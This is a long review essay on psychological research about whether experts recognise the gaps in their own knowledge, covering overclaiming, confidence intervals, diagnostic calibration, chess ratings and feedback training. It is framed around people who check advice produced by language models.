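The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes earlier experiments by the same researchers, in which people who thought they knew a lot about a topic were more likely to claim knowledge of made-up information. In the 2024 paper, by contrast, real knowledge protected against this, most of all among people who felt expert, which makes sense if they are the most tempted to overclaim.

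Since people who know more usually also feel more expert, the two effects can cancel out. For example, suppose that, measured in standard deviations, a one-unit increase in knowledge reduces overclaiming by 0.15 among people who feel equally expert. Suppose also that a one-unit increase in feeling expert raises overclaiming by 0.30 among people who know the same amount. If knowledge and feeling expert correlate at 0.5, the overall association between knowledge and overclaiming is

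−0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0

In such a population, knowledgeable people would overclaim as much as everyone else, even though knowledge itself reduced overclaiming. A credential could increase overclaiming if it raised a person's sense of being an expert more than it raised her knowledge. This might happen to a specialist who moves into a neighbouring field, or to one whose training is 20 years old.

Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people judged more automatically whether they knew a term, and that automatic judgements were associated with less false familiarity. Less knowledgeable people deliberated more and, the researchers suggest, may have convinced themselves that a term was familiar. If so, asking reviewers to think harder about whether they recognise a term might not help those who most need help.

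A study of false memories seems to contradict these results, but it isn't strong evidence that knowledge itself creates false familiarity. Neuroscience News' *Are You Sure?* reports that people who knew more about a topic were almost twice as likely to remember related events that never happened. However, the researchers measured knowledge by the number of true events people remembered. Someone who readily claims to remember events will report more true ones and more false ones, and so will seem both more knowledgeable and more prone to error.

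OBHDP (2025), the journal's newsletter, describes a follow-up in which Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning propose that overclaiming depends on the information surrounding people when they judge what they know. A reviewer usually meets an unfamiliar term in a paragraph that explains and uses it, rather than on a bare list, so the modest protection against overclaiming that experts have on lists might be larger or smaller in review.

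### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The findings of the two 2024 papers, which share an author, David Dunning, seem to conflict on whether expertise hides what people don't know or helps them recognise it. Differences in what participants had to do explain most of the apparent conflict.

Someone who sees an invented term, such as "cholarine" from the 2004 overclaiming literature, has to notice that she knows nothing about it. A chemist knows nearly all the real terms on a physical science list, so one she doesn't recognize stands out. A non-chemist doesn't recognize many of the real terms either. In a quiz like Han and Dunning's, by contrast, the expert who goes wrong often holds a mistaken belief, such as a misreading of p-values she learned as a student. She has to doubt something that feels like knowledge, and being familiar with the topic doesn't help her do that.

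The researchers also counted different gaps. Nobody can know an invented term, so experts and non-experts face the same number of gaps. When Han and Dunning compared confidence in wrong answers, they looked only at gaps that remained after the experts' training. An expert could do well at the first task and badly at the second.

Suppose a language model's answer to the physician in the earlier example recommended trimethoprim despite the methotrexate and also cited a drug that doesn't exist. The physician is familiar with the common antibiotics, so she might well notice that she has never heard of the invented drug and look it up. She would still accept the trimethoprim if she believed that the interaction matters only at high doses. A non-expert would probably miss both faults, but if she had no opinion about the interaction, she might at least realise that she didn't know.

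The papers conflict if both are read as claims about a single ability called metaknowledge. Atir and colleagues take their results as evidence that expertise improves people's ability to tell what they know from what they don't, but invented terms test only part of that ability. To test it more directly, researchers could give the same experts both tasks in the same field and check whether those who reject invented terms are also less sure of their wrong answers. The two tendencies may well be only weakly related.

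### Ranges for unknown numbers

Experts' ranges are better than non-experts' in some respects, but they don't contain the true value more often. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews the few earlier studies. In one, which had no non-experts for comparison, professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management gave ranges that they were 90% or 95% sure of, and the true value typically fell inside 40–60% of the time. In another, currency experts predicted exchange rates more accurately than well-informed novices, but their 90% ranges were no more likely than the novices' to contain the actual rate. Graduate finance students were more overconfident than undergraduates about changes in stock prices, although the students chose among fixed bands instead of setting their own ranges.

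Professional auditors did much better. Their 98% ranges for account balances contained the true figure 93% of the time. But researchers had trained them in detail on probability distributions and let them revise their answers, so their auditing experience may not be why they did better.

McKenzie and colleagues recruited 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone gave 90% ranges for 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, and the instructions told them to expect about four misses in the 40 questions. The students counted as experts on the university and the professionals as experts on the industry, and each group counted as non-experts on the other topic. If one group was more cautious or older, that would affect its answers on both topics, so it couldn't be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

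On questions that asked for a percentage, such as the share of students in graduate programmes, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and non-experts' ranges 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which made them more likely to contain it, but they were also narrower, which made them less likely to. These two effects roughly cancelled out.

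A simple model shows how. Assume that the distance between the truth and the middle of a range follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation s, and let h be half the width of the range. Then:

hit rate = 2Φ(h / s) − 1

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The hit rate depends only on the ratio of h to s, so a person who halves both her typical error and the width of her ranges has the same hit rate. A hit rate of 44% corresponds to a ratio of about 0.58, and one of 90% to about 1.64. Under this model, the experts would have needed ranges about 2.8 times as wide to be well calibrated, and the non-experts about three times as wide.

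Experts in this study seemed to adjust for knowing more, but they didn't allow enough for what they still didn't know, and fell short by nearly the same proportion as non-experts. Their ranges were still more useful. If one person says a house will sell for $480,000–$520,000 and another says $200,000–$800,000, most buyers would prefer the first estimate even if the house sold for $525,000.

On questions that asked for a quantity, experts had a higher hit rate than non-experts, 43% against 36%. Their ranges were again better centred, but not reliably narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this result was an exception. The true answers to the quantity questions about the IT industry averaged more than 27 billion, and the students may have found it hard to make their ranges wide enough for numbers that size. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

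The evidence that experts give narrower ranges is weaker than the evidence that they are overconfident. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites the currency study as evidence that experts are more precise as well as more accurate, but McKenzie and colleagues report that the experts' and novices' ranges in that study did not differ in width. Both papers report that the two groups are often similarly overconfident.

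The experiment tested how knowledge of a topic affects people's ranges, not how practice at estimating affects them. A student, for example, knows a lot about her university but has little reason to estimate what percentage of its students come from San Diego. The auditors' results suggest that experts can do far better with training or feedback on a familiar task.

In a second experiment, 136 other students looked at the percentage questions and predicted how each group had done. They expected the ranges to contain the truth 48% of the time for non-experts and 75% for experts. The actual figures were 41% and 44%. They correctly predicted that experts' ranges would be narrower and better centred. People apparently know that experts are more accurate, but wrongly infer that experts are also much better at judging their own accuracy. An institution could easily make the same mistake when it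 relies on an expert reviewer to say when she is unsure.

### Academics' ratings of their own ignorance

According to an old idea, learning makes people more aware of how much they don't know. If this were right, professors might rate themselves as more ignorant of their discipline than first-year students do. Researchers in Sweden tested the idea in two surveys of historians, physicists, psychologists and medical academics, all with doctorates, and students in the same disciplines. They asked participants to consider everything there is to know in a list of subfields, including what nobody has discovered yet.

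Experts rated their own knowledge higher than students did. In the second survey, 141 experts said on average that they knew 26% of everything there was to know in their discipline's subfields, and 194 students said 16%. In the first survey, 239 experts and 207 students estimated how much they did *not* know, and the experts' estimates were lower. Experts and students didn't differ reliably on how much their discipline as a whole had discovered. In the second survey, both groups put it at a little under half.

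Taken literally, these averages imply that the students, most of whom had studied their discipline for about a year, already knew a third of everything anyone knows about it (16% out of 48%), and that the experts knew nearly 60%. Both figures seem far too high, though probably no one has a clear idea of what a percentage of all possible knowledge would be. Only about a fifth of the people invited completed the surveys, which could also have affected the averages.

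The results are evidence against the idea that experts feel more ignorant than beginners, but they don't show that experts are overconfident. Experts know more, so they should rate themselves higher, and nobody can say what rating would have been accurate.

### The number of unrecognised gaps and their share

Whether an expert underestimates what she doesn't know can depend on whether one counts her unrecognised gaps or calculates their share of all her gaps. *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) illustrates the difference with science quizzes in which members of the public could answer "don't know". A person who was perfectly aware of her gaps would choose "don't know" whenever she didn't know, and so would never give a wrong answer. Wrong answers therefore indicate unrecognised gaps and "don't know" answers indicate recognised ones, apart from slips and deliberate guesses.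 In these quizzes, overconfidence grew with knowledge, though not in a straight line.

Suppose a beginner answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and says "don't know" to 40. A more knowledgeable person gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and says "don't know" to eight. She has fewer unrecognised gaps, 12 against 20, but they make up 60% of all her gaps, compared with a third of the beginner's. Of the questions they answer, the beginner gets a third wrong and the more knowledgeable person 13%. The more knowledgeable person is therefore the better one to ask, but she says "don't know" to a smaller share of the questions she can't answer correctly.

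The claim means something different again under each of the measures that researchers have used to compare experts with non-experts:

| Measure | What the claim would mean | What the comparisons found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence | Experts' average confidence exceeds their accuracy by more | It exceeded it by less, largely because they got more right; on equally hard questions it may exceed it by more |
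| Confidence when wrong | Experts are surer of their mistakes | They were as sure or surer, though they may have made their mistakes on more misleading questions |
| Resolution | Experts' confidence sorts their answers less well | It sorted them about equally badly, but experts had less room to score well |
| Overclaiming | Experts claim to know more invented terms | People who knew more claimed fewer, and people who felt more expert claimed more |
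| 90% ranges | Experts' ranges miss the truth more often | They missed about as often or slightly less often, and were better centred |
| Overall self-ratings | Experts overrate how much of their field they know | They rated themselves higher than students did, but there was no right answer to compare with |

Confidence when wrong is the most important measure for people who check advice line by line, because they decide whether to look up a point based on how confident they are about it. It is also the measure on which experts compare worst with non-experts. Expert reviewers usually have fewer false beliefs, so an error in the advice is less likely to match something they already believe. But when it does match, they are no more likely than non-experts to doubt it.

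## Why knowing a field can hide the gaps in it

Experts may overlook gaps in their own knowledge because people judge whether they know a particular thing partly by how much they think they know about the subject. This explanation has the clearest experimental support. An expert may also hold a false belief that comes to mind as easily as a true one, or forget details without noticing. Other proposals are that confidence earned on one kind of problem spreads to similar problems, and that professions discourage people from saying "I don't know". More than one of these explanations could apply to the same mistake.

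### Feeling knowledgeable about a subject

When someone only half recognises a term, she may not remember whether she has seen it before, so she relies on what she believes about her own knowledge. A physician who thinks she is good at pharmacology might assume she would have heard of a drug interaction if it mattered. She feels she knows the topic, so she doesn't look it up.

*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) tested this kind of inference with invented terms. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 100 people in one study rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 finance terms, three of which didn't exist (one was "pre-rated stocks"). People who thought they knew more about finance claimed to know more about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

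The link was specific to the subject. People who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology. Fradera (2015) reports in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* that this held after the researchers adjusted for people's confidence in their general knowledge, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result.

To check whether people were overclaiming just to look good, the researchers warned one set of 49 participants that some of the terms were made up. This gave anyone who only wanted to impress the researchers a good reason to stop. Fradera reports that the warning made people more willing to say they had never heard of a term, but those who felt more knowledgeable still overclaimed more than the others, by about as much as before.

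To test whether feeling expert causes overclaiming, the researchers randomly assigned participants to an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable about geography, and they then claimed more familiarity with places that don't exist than either of the other groups did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge* gives Lake Othello, Wisconsin, as an example of these places. Thinking about American places can't alone explain the difference, because the hard quiz also got people to do that.

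The experiments are good evidence that feeling expert can produce false familiarity. They aren't evidence about experts, despite Fradera's headline, because they measured or changed how knowledgeable people felt. A medical licence might make doctors feel knowledgeable, as the easy quiz did for participants, but doctors also have a great deal of real knowledge, which the quiz didn't supply.

People seem to make a similar inference when they predict what they will remember. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* found that people relied too much on their familiarity with a subject when judging how well they had learned particular facts about it. Studying the facts grouped by topic contributed to this overreliance.

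### What an introductory course does

Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, found that introductory courses made students worse at noticing what they don't know. Over a semester of introductory finance, students' claims to know invented finance terms rose by 56% relative to their initial level, compared with 8% among students taking an unrelated class, according to INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025). The finance students also became more confident that they could answer questions about the invented terms, even when the researchers gave them an incentive to be accurate. A class in psychology and law had a similar effect, and its students were still overclaiming more two years later.

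Students who chose finance courses may already have been more inclined to see themselves as financially minded. The researchers therefore also ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to a short lesson on GPS or on another topic. People who had the GPS lesson claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the lesson hadn't covered, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' test scores. This second result is closer to a reviewer's situation, since most of the terms she doesn't know will be real.

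Atir and Dunning attribute the effect partly to students feeling more expert. They also think a little knowledge gives people a framework into which they can fit things they have never learned. For example, a student who has learned what an annualised return is might decide that "annualized credit" means the total someone borrows in a year, without feeling that she is guessing.

### False beliefs that feel like knowledge

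The student's made-up definition is a small example of a more general problem. When someone asks a person about something she has a false belief about, an answer comes to mind, perhaps at once, and it feels the same as a correct one. The science blog The NESS (2015) quotes Dunning describing incompetent people as "buoyed by something that feels to them like knowledge".

He was writing about people who know little, but experts may have more opportunity to hold false beliefs of this kind. A beginner who has never heard of methotrexate has no belief about which doses are safe with trimethoprim, but the physician in the earlier example does, because she once learned a rule and got it slightly wrong. If she has since prescribed the two drugs together a few times and none of those patients came back ill, she has practised recalling the mistake without any sign that it was one. Her answer might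 well come to mind faster than the correct one does for a colleague who learned it last month. Going over her answer again may not help her, just as it did not help the algebra student in Fraundorf and colleagues' example.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. The explanation fits Han and Dunning's finding that experts were at least as confident as non-experts when wrong, and the compound-interest study described earlier, in which people who applied a wrong rule were quite sure of their answers. But the people in both studies already held their false beliefs, and questions that people have false beliefs about may differ in other ways from questions they can't answer. A cleaner experiment would be to teach one group a wrong rule, another the right rule and a third nothing, then ask all three the same questions. If the explanation is right, the first two groups should be about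 equally confident and the third much less so.

### Forgetting what one once understood

Specialists who once studied a subject closely may mistake their memory of understanding it for understanding it now. Fisher and Keil's *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) tested how accurately people judge their ability to explain things. Expertise made people more confident that they could explain a wide range of topics, but after giving full explanations, they were surprised by how limited their understanding was.

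In the first experiment, people with more education accurately judged their explanations of topics they knew from general familiarity, so they weren't poor judges of themselves in general. In the second, more educated people overrated how well they could explain topics related to their college major. A third experiment suggested that this happened because people didn't recognise how much detailed information they had forgotten.

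The experts here were people who had studied a subject in college, a much weaker criterion than practising in it. A working physician probably remembers the parts of her training that she regularly uses with patients. She is more likely to have trouble with something she learned thoroughly but rarely needs. For example, she may remember that methotrexate interferes with folate and believe she can still explain how, but have forgotten the steps that would tell her why a second drug acting on folate is dangerous. If a language model then gives her a smooth but faulty explanation, she could easily mistake it for the one she used to know.

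It is somewhat unclear how to interpret people's surprise. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) reports that explaining one thing can show people that they overestimate how well they understand unrelated things. So someone who rates her understanding lower after trying to explain a topic may have found a gap in her knowledge of it, or she may have become less confident about everything. It is hard to tell which without grading her explanation against a standard. But a general loss of confidence wouldn't obviously explain why educated people judged their understanding accurately on familiar topics and inaccurately on their own major.

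The "curse of knowledge" is a different problem, which affects judgements of what *other* people know. A professor who overestimates what her students know can still be aware of the gaps in her own knowledge. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge (2023)* concluded that learning makes judgements of others' knowledge less accurate because people lack good cues about what others know, not because they rely too heavily on their own knowledge.

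### Confidence carried over to similar problems

Experts might also be overconfident because a problem looks like the ones they are good at. For example, an orthopaedist who has fixed hundreds of adult fractures might see an X-ray of a child's broken leg. The bones have the same names and the break looks familiar. But a child's bones grow from soft areas near their ends, called growth plates, and a screw through one of these can stop the bone growing properly. If the surgeon sees the case as another fracture, she won't realise that she has left her field.

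In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) proposes that experts make mistakes when they recognise surface features, such as shared vocabulary, but miss differences in what causes what. He argues that they stay confident partly because other people keep treating them as authorities and partly because they still recognise patterns as easily as ever. He expects the problem to be worst when two fields use the same words for different processes, when someone wants an answer immediately, and when experts find out late, or never, that they were wrong.

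The theory predicts that experts in one field will do *worse* than people with no relevant training on problems in a second field that looks similar but works differently. Mars writes in his abstract that these experts "reliably underperform novices", as though this were established, but he also says that the paper presents no new empirical results, and an experiment to test the theory is still to come.

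Some of the earlier research he cites supports only parts of the argument. He describes experiments in which people who had trained on one task did worse on another than people who hadn't trained at all. But as he describes them, the two tasks shared an underlying structure and differed on the surface, the reverse of what his theory concerns. For the claim that experts feel no difference when they misapply a pattern, he relies repeatedly on a 1999 paper by Pamela Hinds that, judging by its title, is about predicting how novices will perform. He also notes that surgeons recommend operations more often than internists recommend conservative treatment for identical patients. This shows that training affects judgement, but we can't tell who was wrong without knowing which treatment was better for those patients.

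His one detailed case is the 2008 financial crisis. Physicists and mathematicians had moved into finance and built models of markets with the mathematics they knew. The standard formula for pricing options, for example, uses the same mathematics that describes heat flow. But traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour in response to published models. When many of them followed similar risk models and sold at once, they helped cause the crashes that their models had treated as very unlikely. High pay and years of apparent success gave the modellers little reason to doubt themselves before 2008.

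The story is plausible, but a single case, chosen because it was a disaster, can't show that expertise in physics was the cause. Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, two of the three people who developed the option formula, were financial economists. Mars may be right that people without training in physics would not have built such sophisticated models, but that doesn't mean they would have judged the risks better.

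The theory seems more likely to be right in a weaker form, in which experts do no worse than beginners on an unfamiliar problem but are much surer of their answers. Researchers could test both versions by giving experts and beginners the same problems from a neighbouring field. Some problems would work the way they do in the experts' own field, and others would only appear to. If both groups got 40% of the misleading problems right, but the experts were 80% confident and the beginners 55%, the experts' confidence would have carried over from their own field without making them less accurate than the beginners.

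The 2015 overclaiming experiments suggest that carry-over has limits, because people who felt expert in one subject overclaimed specifically in that subject. A specialist in personal computers would be unlikely to claim false knowledge of Renaissance art. The limit probably depends on where the expert thinks her subject ends. An orthopaedist is unlikely to feel qualified to treat a skin disease, but she may well think of a child's fracture as part of orthopaedics.

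### The cost of saying "I don't know"

An expert who recognises a gap may still hide it. Mars argues that admitting uncertainty harms experts professionally, particularly in court, policy advice and the media, where people want an immediate answer. *Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, similarly notes that admitting a gap at work can feel intimidating. Atir adds that people who feel their expertise is threatened are less likely to do the things that would help them learn.

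A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that admitting ignorance costs a physician one unit of embarrassment, that a wrong answer costs her ten if it comes to light, and that only 5% of wrong answers do. If she is just guessing between two options, answering has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.25 units, so she is better off answering. If half of all wrong answers came to light, the expected cost would be 2.5 units, and she would be better off admitting that she didn't know. (The cost to the patient of a wrong answer doesn't appear in either calculation.)

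In both cases she is well aware of her gap, and a confidential quiz would show this. But a colleague who sees only her answer can't distinguish her from someone with a false belief. If she never looks the point up and nobody corrects her, she may later remember her guess as something she knew, and no longer be aware of the gap.

Wanting to look good explains only some false claims to knowledge. Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* says that people try to appear smarter when they think others are judging them, but that some overclaiming is honest. The experiments with warnings and incentives support this, since people kept overclaiming even when they had a reason not to. Evidence from personality research is mixed. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found no link with narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, but earlier work had linked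 a tendency to overclaim to other forms of self-enhancement.

None of this shows how much incentives matter in a profession. A student who admits she has never heard of "pre-rated stocks" loses almost nothing, but a consultant who admits ignorance in front of her team may feel she has lost a lot.

### Why more knowledge can also help

In the 2024 studies by Atir and colleagues, more knowledgeable people claimed to know fewer invented terms, which counts against the idea that knowing many related words is itself the problem. Fradera describes how such words could mislead people, with real words such as "metabolic" and "complex" making invented ones like "meta-toxin" seem familiar. But if knowing a field only made everything in it feel familiar, more knowledgeable people should have claimed to know more invented terms.

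Introductory courses can increase overclaiming even if knowledge reduces it, because they also raise the feeling of expertise. With the invented figures from the previous section, a course would reduce overclaiming only if it raised knowledge more than twice as much as it raised the feeling of expertise. A first course may well not do that, though years of further study might.

The other finding from 2024, that more knowledgeable people judge terms more automatically, is harder to apply. Experts may judge quickly because they know the vocabulary so well that unfamiliar terms stand out. Their speed would then be a result of their knowledge and wouldn't itself improve accuracy, so telling less knowledgeable reviewers to trust their first reaction might not help them.

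People can recognise the name of something they can no longer explain, so being good at recognising terms does little to help them notice details they have forgotten. It does just as little to help them notice false beliefs.

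## Whether feedback and training improve self-knowledge

Practice makes people better judges of their own accuracy mainly when they learn quickly and clearly whether they were right, and physicians often don't get that feedback. Feedback and training can reduce overconfidence, sometimes within a single session. There is much less evidence that they help people pick out their wrong answers, which is what someone checking automated advice most needs to do.

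### What practice does on its own

Weather forecasters are the usual example of experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Forecasters across the United States have given the public a probability of rain since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities of this kind. Their job is ideal for learning calibration because they make hundreds of forecasts a year and soon find out whether it rained.

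Bridge players also see their results quickly. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites the weather research and Gideon Keren's 1987 study of bridge players as evidence that plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence. But the feedback doesn't improve every kind of prediction. For *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) had members of a bridge club predict their results before each session over two months. They knew how good they were compared with the other players and remembered their past results without bias, yet they kept overestimating how well they would do, especially the weaker players. Simons suggests that they were too optimistic about the next session, not ignorant of their own skill.

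Fraundorf and colleagues point out that a physician may never find out that she misdiagnosed a patient, because the patient may recover anyway, go to another treatment centre, or die. According to *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), people often take a lack of feedback as a sign that they were right.

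Suppose a physician is right only 70% of the time when she feels 90% sure. If she learned the outcomes of 100 such diagnoses, she would see about 30 errors where she expected 10, and would almost certainly notice the difference. If she learned the outcomes of only three, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that she got all three right and would see no reason to doubt herself. The outcomes she hears about may also be unrepresentative, since a patient she misdiagnosed might well see another doctor instead.

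Experience without good feedback can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites research in which police officers became more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gained experience. Officers may wait years for a verdict, and even then they may not learn who lied to them. In the paper's first study, 183 adults guessed strangers' weights from photographs. Older people guessed no more accurately than younger ones, but they were slightly more certain about how other participants had scored (a correlation of 0.16). Because this link with age is weak and did not appear when the researchers asked for ranges, it is only modest evidence about experience in general and little evidence about any particular profession.

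### Physicians' confidence in their diagnoses

In *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis*, Meyer and Singh (2016) argue that overconfident physicians stop gathering information too early. They draw on a 2013 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, in which 118 American general internists diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. Each case came in stages, from the patient's history to definitive test results, and the internists rated their confidence from 0 to 10 at every stage. They diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly, with an average confidence of 7.2, and 6% of the harder ones, with an average confidence of 6.4.

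If these confidence ratings are read as percentages, the internists were 17 points overconfident on the easier cases and 58 points overconfident on the harder ones. Some of that increase was inevitable, for the reasons behind the hard-easy effect, and almost any confidence looks excessive when 94% of diagnoses are wrong. It is more revealing that accuracy fell by about 50 points while confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. Meyer and Singh report that the physicians tended to remain overconfident and keep their existing diagnosis as new results came in.

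Physicians in academic settings were better calibrated than others. Meyer and Singh suggest that teaching makes them examine their own reasoning, and that specialists and test results may give them faster feedback, but acknowledge that this is conjecture. If academic physicians also diagnosed more cases correctly, that could explain some of their better calibration.

Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents (physicians in specialist training) found the cases they misdiagnosed more complex than the ones they got right and put more effort into them, so they had some sense of where they were struggling. But they wanted to consult an outside resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, which was not a statistically significant difference. They may not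 have taken difficulty as a reason to check, or may have checked for other reasons, such as habit.

Dentists and dental students in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* also had trouble knowing which of their diagnoses to doubt. Across seven cases, the share of correct diagnoses ranged from 35% to 70%, but average confidence ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10. They were slightly more confident about the case that 35% of them got right than about one that 54% got right.

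Readers of skin images judged their own accuracy better. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of facial melanoma, found that participants at all levels of experience were more often right when they were more confident. A second opinion on their less confident diagnoses would therefore have caught a good share of the errors, but about 20–24% of their high-confidence diagnoses were also wrong.

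### Chess players who know their ratings

Even accurate feedback over many years doesn't remove overconfidence. Tournament chess players have official, public ratings calculated from their results. Patrick Heck and colleagues surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries for *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025). The players had competed in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years, yet on average they said their true ability was 89 points above their rating. About 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

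The rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, converts a difference in ratings into an expected result. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a player rated D points above her opponent:

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a difference of 89 points, this comes to about 0.625. A player who believes she is 89 points better than her rating should therefore expect to score 62.5 points in 100 games against someone with the same rating. The opponent would score 37.5, a ratio of five to three, which the paper calls "nearly 2 to 1". An accurately rated player should expect 50 points.

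A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. Ratings can lag behind ability, so a player who was improving quickly might have been right to claim a higher one. But for most of those who fell short, the rating was probably more accurate than their own estimate.

Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and top-rated players were calibrated. This may be because the best players have better insight, but general overconfidence combined with regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. The Dunning-Kruger effect is disputed on the same grounds.

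People probably learn more about their own ability from feedback when results clearly reflect skill. In *Overconfidence in tournaments*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) asked chess and poker players to predict how they would place. Both groups were too optimistic, but the chess players made informed guesses while the poker players' were essentially random. Luck matters more in poker, so a player can learn less about her skill from a bad result.

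Feedback on specific mistakes may still help experts, even though the chess players stayed overconfident. The chess research measured players' beliefs about their overall skill, not about particular facts. A player could overrate herself by 89 points and still know which endgames she plays badly. She also knows her official rating but thinks she is better than it suggests. The physician with the wrong belief about methotrexate has no such rating to dispute, and one call from a pharmacist might correct her.

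### Three things "training works" can mean

Researchers may say that training worked because average confidence fell, calibration improved, or resolution improved, but these are very different results for someone who has to find her own mistakes.

The first column below repeats the results of the expert in the earlier worked example, and the other columns show what each change might look like on its own. She gets 80 of the 100 questions right in every column.

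| | Before training | Only less confident | Better calibrated | Better resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence ratings she uses | 95% and 70% | 75% and 50% | 89% and 57% | 95% and 70% |
| Answers given the higher rating | 72, of which 8 wrong | 72, of which 8 wrong | 72, of which 8 wrong | 60, of which 3 wrong |
| Average confidence | 88% | 68% | 80% | 85% |
| Calibration error | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.006 |
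| Resolution | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

In the second column she has lowered her confidence too far, so her calibration is worse than before. In the third she has learned that answers she used to give at 95% are right only 89% of the time, and she now gives confidence ratings that match her accuracy. This helps anyone who relies on her stated confidence, but if she looks up only her lower-rated answers, she still misses the same eight errors.

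In the last column she is still somewhat overconfident, but five of those eight errors are now among the answers she doubts. She looks up 40 answers instead of 28 and catches 17 errors instead of 12.

Lower confidence could also help if she looked up every answer below a fixed confidence level, such as 80%, because all her answers in the second column would fall below it. But she would then be checking all 100 answers, and a rule requiring her to check everything would achieve the same without training.

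### Showing physicians the right diagnosis

In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) tested the most obvious kind of feedback, telling physicians the right answer. They randomly assigned 69 general-practice residents in Rotterdam to two groups. All the residents diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 9. After each case, one group compared their diagnosis with the correct one, shown next to it, while the other group went straight to the next case.

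The cases were hard, and the groups with and without feedback both got a little over 40% of them right. Feedback did not reliably improve calibration. Average overconfidence was 0.15 with feedback and 0.22 without it, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.176). The average distance between confidence and accuracy was slightly larger with feedback (0.46 against 0.42), but this difference wasn't significant either.

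The researchers then looked separately at right and wrong diagnoses, an analysis they had not planned beforehand:

| Average confidence (1–9) | No feedback | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnoses | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect diagnoses | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Residents who got feedback were more underconfident about their correct diagnoses than residents who didn't (p = 0.013), but the groups were about equally overconfident about their incorrect ones. To notice more of her errors, a resident would have to lose confidence in her incorrect diagnoses while staying confident in her correct ones. With feedback, the difference in confidence between correct and incorrect diagnoses shrank by about a third, so confidence became a poorer guide to which diagnoses needed checking. A resident who acted on these ratings would probably order more tests for patients she had already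 diagnosed correctly and catch few additional mistakes. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, so firm conclusions would require repeating the experiment.

Kuhn and colleagues offer two explanations. Seeing so many mistakes may have made residents generally cautious. This would also explain why the same kind of feedback had improved calibration on easy cases in an earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues. Participants got most of those diagnoses right, so they could have become better calibrated just by settling on a high confidence rating. The other explanation is that residents don't learn from a correct diagnosis what should have made them doubt their own. A resident may learn that a patient with back pain had an infected spine without learning which detail of the case pointed to it.

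Staal and colleagues tested fuller feedback by showing 20 chest X-rays to medical interns, who chose among five possible diagnoses. Some interns got no feedback, some learned only whether they were right, and some also got the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. The interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without help, and 116 finished both parts.

Interns with no feedback got 49% of the new X-rays right, compared with 65% for those who learned whether they were right and 68% for those who got explanations. If their confidence ratings from 0 to 10 are read as percentages, the averages were 57%, 64% and 64% respectively. So the interns without feedback were overconfident by about eight points, while those with feedback were slightly underconfident. The interns with feedback were no less confident than the others, but they had learned to read X-rays more accurately.

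The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns also became better at judging themselves. They mainly measured calibration by how well an intern's average confidence predicted her average accuracy, which doesn't show whether she knew which X-rays she had misread. Average confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy without feedback, and 12% and 19% with the two kinds of feedback. On difficult X-rays it accounted for 1–2% in every group, although the test contained only two of these. The interns were tested immediately after practice, on new X-rays with the same five possibilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long the gains last or whether they carry over to other kinds of images.

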